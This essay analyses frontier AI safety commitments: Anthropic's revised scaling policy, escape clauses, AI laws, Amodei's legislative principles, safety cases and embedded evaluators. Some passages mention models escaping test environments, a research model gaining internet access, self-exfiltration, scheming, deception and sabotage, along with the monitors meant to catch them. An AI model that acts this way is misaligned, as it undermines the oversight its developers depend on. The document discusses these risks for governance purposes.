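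He also argues that declaring a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude from the tests that it hadn't. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions.

In the invented example, a company that stops training loses 100, and one that openly breaks its word loses 40. If the evidence is ambiguous, a company can rule that the model has not reached the threshold and lose nothing. Raising the penalty for breaking a promise would only make that ruling more attractive.

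Later events give some support to Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic declared its research threshold met after it had removed the burdensome response. But investors' right to sue over omissions from the prospectus gave it another reason to be candid. OpenAI is a partial counterexample. It declared Astra Critical while its framework still called for a halt in development, though it then interpreted that requirement leniently.

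To deal with the pressure, a company could also keep the expensive response but let an outsider decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Karnofsky replies that suitable reviewers hardly exist yet, that an unfair one could do great damage, and that Anthropic would struggle to answer in public without revealing private details. He wanted to start trial reviews at once but require reviews only at a very high level of capability. Anthropic has since given METR much more access, which suggests that outside review is practical, though METR still has no power to declare a threshold met.

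### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics argue that a promise is not a commitment if its maker can rewrite it, and that people had relied on Anthropic's policy anyway. Much of the dispute took place on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to act differently.

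In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reproduces an earlier exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft the policy, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called the complaint lazy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had only been explaining what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

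Habryka compared this to a website whose owners promise never to share private messages. A week later, they change the privacy policy, as one of its clauses allows, and share everyone's messages. Few users would accept that the promise had only described the policy at the time. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which announced its change before reaching the higher thresholds, but it shows why the right to amend did not reassure people.

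Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of the point. He wrote that the company, much of the original text and many employees had given "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than now made sense. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part, though he thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example of it. His admission is stronger evidence than the critics' memories, because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

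Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Thomas disagreed about how much this harmed people who relied on the policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He disagreed about regulation, arguing that trying a rule voluntarily lets people discover that it is bad before it becomes law. Nobody has shown how many people took jobs or dropped objections because of the policy.

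The LessWrong commenter aysja thought it was misleading to present the change as the natural development of a living document, and Mowshowitz agreed. He welcomed Anthropic's honesty in announcing the change early, but expected the change to make later agreements between companies and governments harder. He now reads the company's commitments as statements of intent.

The critics generally did not want Anthropic to pause just because it had once promised to. Habryka had other reasons for wanting the company to stop scaling, but he thought the old policy was unworkable and that pausing because of it would be a mistake. He had long predicted, correctly, that Anthropic would change its security standard for the most capable models before having to meet it.

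Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant sacrifice. In November, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. That was a sacrifice, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it was hardly an extended pause, so it counts partly against his prediction.

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the change at first, then came to a more favourable view. They considered three options:

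- Anthropic could have kept its promise and actually paused, at the risk of falling behind.
- It could have kept the promise but used an exception to proceed, which would have given it a reason to play down the added risk.
- It could drop the promise, explain why and become more open about its decisions.

They preferred the last, but thought losing the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought the company could easily have promised more, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of very capable models.

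### Escape clauses

Each of the earlier policies had an escape clause, so none promised a pause in all circumstances. METR's 2023 proposal had one too.

| Policy | When the developer may relax its safeguards | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Other developers' scaling is unacceptably dangerous, and it has tried every other way to prevent the danger | Tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe |
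| Anthropic, 2023 | There is an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case publicly where possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and creates a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it adds no meaningful risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

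Anthropic's exception became much wider in its second version. The 2023 exception applied only if somebody was close to causing a catastrophe, whereas the 2024 one required only that a less careful rival be near one of Anthropic's thresholds.

The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is easier for outsiders to check than Anthropic's because it depends on a rival's release, which everyone can see. Anthropic's also depended on what a rival was about to do, which outsiders rarely know. OpenAI must also stay more careful than the rival, which limits how far it can relax its commitments, though it could still relax them a lot if the rival were reckless.

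Anthropic rewrote its policy without using its escape clause. It said the situation the clause was meant for had not yet arisen, but looked likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky had considered keeping the clause in reserve. He feared that nobody would be alarmed when Anthropic used it, and that other companies would learn they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also thought staff couldn't work towards two incompatible plans at once.

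An appendix to Anthropic's version 3.0 replaces the old clause with promises that depend on competitors. These promises use the policy's term "highly capable", which for now means able to double the pace of AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
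- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The first promise is also hard to trigger. Anthropic's November declaration might satisfy the part about soon having a highly capable model, but the company would still need clear evidence that its rivals were well behind.

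Conditional promises can help if each company would prefer to be careful when the others are too. Two such companies could safely slow down together if each could see what the other was doing. Without good evidence, each would assume the other was not slowing down, and so would not slow down either. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which of its scenarios applies. Karnofsky says these promises signal the company's intentions and were not meant to solve the wider coordination problem. The common limits that OpenAI proposed in November would need the same kind of evidence.

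### What the law adds

A law could take the decision away from the company, but none of the four main sets of rules does this for capability thresholds. METR (2026) compared the four in a guide updated in July.

| Rules | In force | Who sets the capability thresholds | What the rules add |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The company | Fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including breaches of its own framework |
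| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The company | A more detailed framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | The company | A yearly independent audit of whether it followed the required procedures |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The company, which must justify the remaining risk to the EU's AI Office | Minimum security and outside evaluation |

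All of these rules use computing power to determine which developers they cover, and the state laws also use revenue. But no state law specifies which safeguard a company needs when a model can help someone make a weapon. The company chooses the safeguard in its own framework, which it must then follow.

The EU Code comes closest to fixing a safeguard. A company must aim to protect its frontier models from outside attackers other than states and from insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out, whatever thresholds the company sets. It should also bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is similar to or safer than an existing one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. A company that hasn't, such as Meta, must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

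The state laws make secretly breaking a promise only slightly more expensive. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. That would hardly influence a company facing an expensive pause, although bad publicity might cost it more. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out that the law also creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

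SB 53 still lets a company amend its framework, provided it publishes any "material modification" and its reasons within 30 days. DLA Piper notes that the law does not define "material modification". Kydland and Prescott wanted a delay before a new rule took effect, but SB 53 lets a company change its framework up to 30 days before telling the public. The law therefore stops a company from quietly ignoring its framework, but the company can still weaken it and explain why, which is roughly what Anthropic did with the RSP in February.

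Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document the law enforces. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so the penalties probably apply mainly to that framework, not the RSP. The rules against misleading statements may still cover some of what a company says elsewhere.

Someone also has to notice a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California would have to rely on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to detect one. Illinois's auditors should help from 2028, but they will check whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

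Even a firm duty can be unclear in scope. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. It suggests that uncertainty about what the EU's reporting duty covers may partly explain this.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish and carry out safety frameworks, despite the US government's opposition to state regulation. Karnofsky had observed that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz objected that, by the same reasoning, companies that commit to less give lawmakers less to copy. Karnofsky answers that modest safeguards in use will influence the law more than ambitious ones that nobody has built.

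### Amodei's principles

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, went beyond the California and New York laws by calling for regular risk reports and independent evaluators. In September, seven months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower capability gains so that safety work could keep up.

He went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

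1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test every frontier model. The government could block not only a release but also training and internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices.
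4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

No existing law gives anyone outside the company the power described in the second principle. If a regulator could block training, the company could not avoid that decision by amending its own framework. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

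The fifth principle would turn if-then commitments into law. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models without matching improvements in safety and security. Whoever wrote those thresholds would face the same difficulties Anthropic did when it wrote its own. But a regulator would not lose revenue by declaring that a model had reached a threshold, so it would face less of the pressure Karnofsky described.

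Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles voluntarily. Its two-week wait applies to research on making later models more capable, but not to safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the company's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he recommends. The shorter wait is consistent with Anthropic's argument that it can accept stricter rules only if its rivals do too, but it also means that Anthropic gives up little unless a law passes.

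Amodei now agrees with critics of voluntary commitments that self-regulation isn't enough. He argues that a single careless company could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved safely. He still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it.

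A law may not pass soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate after seeing the consequences of doing nothing. Until a law passes, Anthropic can shorten the 14-day wait as easily as lengthen it, and it describes its own measures as experiments.

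## What to fix in advance and what to leave open

A developer that keeps the right to revise its plan still has to decide which parts to write down now. Flood planners have faced that choice for longer, but their answers apply to AI developers only where the two problems are alike.

### Sea level and AI capability

| | Sea level | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Change during the lead time | About 11 centimetres in the 30 years London allows for a new barrier, at the recent rate | Often one or more new generations of models |
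| Link to harm | Engineers can calculate when water will pass a wall | Experts dispute it, and better defences can change it |
| Measurement | Gauges whose units stay the same | Tests that models outgrow and may recognise |
| Who drives the change | Mostly people outside the planner's control | The developer and its rivals |
| Rivalry | Little | A developer that waits can lose its lead |
| Reversibility | The water recedes, but a barrier is there for generations | Nobody can recall stolen weights, but many safeguards are easy to remove |

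The biggest difference between AI safety planning and coastal planning is speed. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals. In the October 2026 version, Anthropic thought its systems might automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". Its main security goal, a long list of improvements to protect its models and their training, is due on 1 July 2027. This goal isn't among those Anthropic expects to have mostly finished by the time such systems arrive. Anthropic has since declared its research threshold met, almost eight months before the security deadline, so by the standards of coastal planning the security work is late.

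Unlike a flood planner, an AI developer can slow the growth of the hazard it is planning for. Amodei thinks the danger depends heavily on what developers choose to do, so he rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. But developers also face pressures that flood planners don't, because they profit when capability rises and a rival may overtake them if they stop.

Many AI safeguards are also easier to undo than a flood barrier like London's. A developer can switch off a classifier that proves unnecessary. A false alarm therefore often does a developer less harm than it would do London, which is a reason to set triggers for AI safeguards low. The exception is a long halt, because a developer may never recover the lead it loses.

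Developers can still decide when to act by counting back the lead time from a threshold, and they can do cheap preparatory work early. But they can't wait as long between revisions as London, which can revise its whole plan every ten years because the sea level changes so little in between.

### Attempts to apply the method to AI

Nobody appears to have published a pathways map for a frontier developer, with a lead time and a sell-by date for each safeguard, though several writers have borrowed from the same family of methods.

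*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series for AI governance researchers, proposes simulating how technology and society interact. Researchers would vary the uncertain assumptions and look for policies that do well on several goals whichever assumptions are true. This is attractive because researchers don't have to agree on a forecast first. However, they must specify how each policy changes the danger, which is what developers know least about. If they specify this incorrectly, good results across thousands of runs don't show that a policy would work.

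*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that governments using AI handle different classes of risk differently, change how public bodies operate, and choose rules that would work under several scenarios for AI progress to 2030. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators have the resources to act early and scale up, that they respond quickly when conditions change, and that they use risk thresholds suited to complex systems.

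*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) comes closest to the idea of recalibration. It argues that, from the start, policymakers should build in ways to revise a policy or roll it back, so that changing course isn't exceptional or politically damaging. It also proposes tracking wider effects, such as shifts in market structure and new kinds of failure.

This advice is reasonable but general. A developer also needs to know when to commit to a particular response and when to wait.

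### A rough calculation

Suppose a company writes a branch now, before the capability exists. As an invented example, say the response has a 60% chance of turning out to be the right one, and the company has a 70% chance of keeping its word. The branch then helps in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of cases.

The company could instead decide later, but this helps only if evidence arrives early enough for a response to work and the company judges it correctly and acts on it. Suppose the company judges correctly 90% of the time, because it will have a real model to examine, but acts only 60% of the time, because it has made no promise.

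| Chance that evidence arrives in time | Deciding later helps | The written branch helps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 27% | 42% |
| 95% | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 51% | 42% |

Changing only the timing of the evidence changes which choice is better. Fixing the response in advance and waiting are equally good when evidence arrives in time in 0.42 ÷ (0.9 × 0.6) = 78% of cases. Waiting is better for someone who expects it to arrive in time more often than that.

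Better judgement would not make up for late evidence. If evidence arrives in time in only half of cases, even perfect judgement would raise the value of deciding later to 30%. A company could close the gap only if it were determined enough to act on at least 93% of the warnings it understood.

Average sea level is probably close to the 95% case. A dangerous AI capability may be nearer 50%, or lower if it appears suddenly. Some flood indicators are no better. For example, the New Zealand researchers who counted small floods had only 50% confidence that their trigger would come in time.

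The calculation overstates how often the written branch helps, because it assumes that somebody always notices in time that the condition has been met. If that happens only 80% of the time, the branch helps in 34% of cases, and waiting becomes the better choice once timely evidence is more than 62% likely. The calculation also leaves out the harm from a wrong response, and a branch does not help against a danger that nobody listed.

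A bigger omission is that a company can write a branch now and replace the response if better evidence arrives in time. If that happens half the time, the response will be right in (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 75% of cases. With the same 70% chance of keeping its word, the company succeeds in 53% of cases, more than with either method alone.

But a company that can replace a response can also weaken it. If the freedom to revise cut the chance of keeping the promise from 70% to below 56%, the company would have done better with a branch it couldn't change. The safe amount of freedom depends on which part of the plan the company wants to revise.

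### Indicator, trigger value and response

A developer that picks its tests after seeing the results can pick flattering ones, which is a good reason to fix the **indicator** in advance. But tests become less useful over time, so a developer can fix the question, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, and leave the choice of test open. When it replaces a test, it should run the old and new versions side by side at least once, so that the change can't hide a rise in capability.

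The case for fixing a trigger value in advance is that nobody can argue with the number afterwards, but it has to be a number the company can measure. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer. Although the rule looked strict, staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It is more realistic to fix a value for the next model or two, along with a date for setting the next value.

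Deciding the response in advance gives engineers time to build it. Anthropic now considers a list of specific controls for future models "overly rigid", so it asks for safety arguments instead. This approach suits safeguards whose design depends on the model, but it suits model security less well, because developers will need security whichever danger comes first. Developers can therefore set a deadline for it instead of tying it to a trigger.

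The roadmap does this. Anthropic calls its entries public goals, not hard commitments, and promises to grade its progress. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records what happened to the earlier ones:

| Goal | Target date in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April | Two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | 1 April | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
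| Work out what extreme security would need and cost | 15 May, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July | Anthropic considered it done by 8 July |
| Check systematically that training fits Claude's constitution, a public statement of how the model should behave | 1 October | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |

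The jailbreak goal is the most convincing success, because Anthropic had named the comparison in advance and had only "moderate confidence" of winning it. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human submissions on 24 pairings of a question with a classifier. The system won 23 and tied the other, in a day or two instead of weeks or months. The comparison covered only eight questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic judged the results.

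The constitution goal shows how a softer goal can lapse. Anthropic tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also no longer routinely runs one check on its training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That may have been sensible, but outsiders can't tell. They can at least see from the public log that the goal is gone and that another deadline slipped by more than four months.

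### The default when evidence is unclear

Companies rarely get a clear answer about whether a model has a dangerous capability, so the rule for unclear cases often matters more than the threshold. A company can write that rule without understanding the capability, and the rule applies when the pressure to release is greatest. Anthropic relied on such a rule when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

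A more recent example is Anthropic's old threshold for automating a junior researcher's work. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case that the model would not pursue dangerous goals. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That promise replaced a difficult judgement with a much easier one, and a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary report.

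OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines require a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Pausing is therefore the default, whereas under the company's 30-minute rule from August, staff had to decide to pause.

### Who decides, and on what argument

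Naming the decision-maker in advance stops a company from looking for a more agreeable one later. OpenAI combines this with safety cases, a method that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to other safety-critical industries. Each case applies to a particular use, because a good argument for letting staff use a model may not justify selling it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Using a safety case fixes in advance who has to prove what, but leaves open what evidence they use.

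Under OpenAI's guidelines, a team must show that its training won't teach the model to misbehave, that the model can't get out of its test environment, and that monitors will catch known kinds of bad behaviour. Someone else then looks for flaws in the team's argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Finally, senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and each of them can reportedly veto the run. If a new flaw might invalidate the argument, OpenAI must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

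An individual veto is a strong rule because one worried person can stop a run that everyone else supports. But all the people who hold the veto work for OpenAI, which was still implementing the guidelines when it published them. OpenAI also admits that it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

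Stage reviews fix in advance when a company must make a decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns different safeguards to each stage: sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against large-scale misuse after release. A company always knows when a model is about to move to the next stage, so the review doesn't depend on a capability test. But the review doesn't address problems that arise in the middle of a stage, such as the research model that gained internet access in September.

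### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders can check the argument if they can see the evidence. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help attackers. Evaluators can read this unpublished material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic started with METR and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

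OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and lists four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks assessing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

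The terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

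There are also limits on publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the pledge.

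Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the evaluator's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. A company should agree to this before the work starts, because it will be least willing to do so after a bad finding. The scope of the work can stay open, since nobody knows at the outset where the problems are.

Assessors and safety cases work well together. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will test claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion". If an assessor disproves such a claim, the leaders who hold a veto have a definite reason to use it.

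### Review dates

Outsiders can check a date more easily than any other part of a plan. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, it had to list the delay among its failures to follow the RSP. Amodei also set a date when he promised to reconsider the current release delay in January, though the company will decide for itself whether its progress is satisfactory.

The risk reports that Anthropic must publish every three to six months are the most developed example. Each must describe the state of the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication and explain why the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must also report missed roadmap goals and noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report. If it started using an important model internally between reports, it must discuss whether that decision still seems reasonable.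 At least 200 employees receive the full version, so many people inside the company could criticize a misleading public summary.

The reports don't have to be favorable, and the August report has a section on the limitations of its argument about misalignment. It also includes Claude's review of that argument, which is an interesting experiment but hardly an independent check.

When the interval between reports is fixed, more progress happens in each interval as development speeds up. In the policy's example, effective compute grows 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double speed. Six months at double speed therefore brings the same 9-fold growth as a normal year. To keep the same amount of progress between reports, the company would have to halve the interval.

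Anthropic partly covers this with extra reports. It must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches that conclusion.

### The amendment rule

A plan's rules constrain a company only as much as the rule for changing the plan allows. On 8 July 2026, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research by specifying that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR later found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, one week after the change.

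Anthropic had a fair reason for the edit. It wanted the threshold to capture research that keeps accelerating, and said this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The edit probably didn't affect the result, because progress was speeding up. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a clarification made so close to the threshold is honest or convenient.

A developer could deal with this by tightening rules at once but loosening them only after a public notice period, and never for a model it had already begun to test. In the earlier calculation, this approach would keep most of the benefit of revision while making the promise harder to escape. However, a bad safeguard would stay in force for a few more weeks or months.

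Anthropic's roadmap contains a mild commitment to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company can't achieve it. The RSP has no notice period. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, three weeks after declaring the research threshold met.

### Does procedure constrain anyone?

Critics can object that a company could publish every report on time, answer the dissenters, cooperate with the assessors and still release a dangerous model. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 RSP this way on his blog, thezvi. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, he writes, and "They decide what is a good argument."

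The objection holds for procedures that only produce information. They can still make a bad decision more embarrassing or expensive, as when METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the research threshold. But these procedures work only if a regulator, an investor or the company's staff can act on the information. Apollo's principles acknowledge that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

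Some procedures change what happens when nobody acts. At OpenAI, a training run is supposed to stop if everyone ignores a priority alert, whereas at Anthropic, training continues if everyone ignores a risk report. Anthropic could give its reports more force by promising to stop its largest training runs whenever a report is late or an outside reviewer finds that the report lacks the evidence to support its conclusion.
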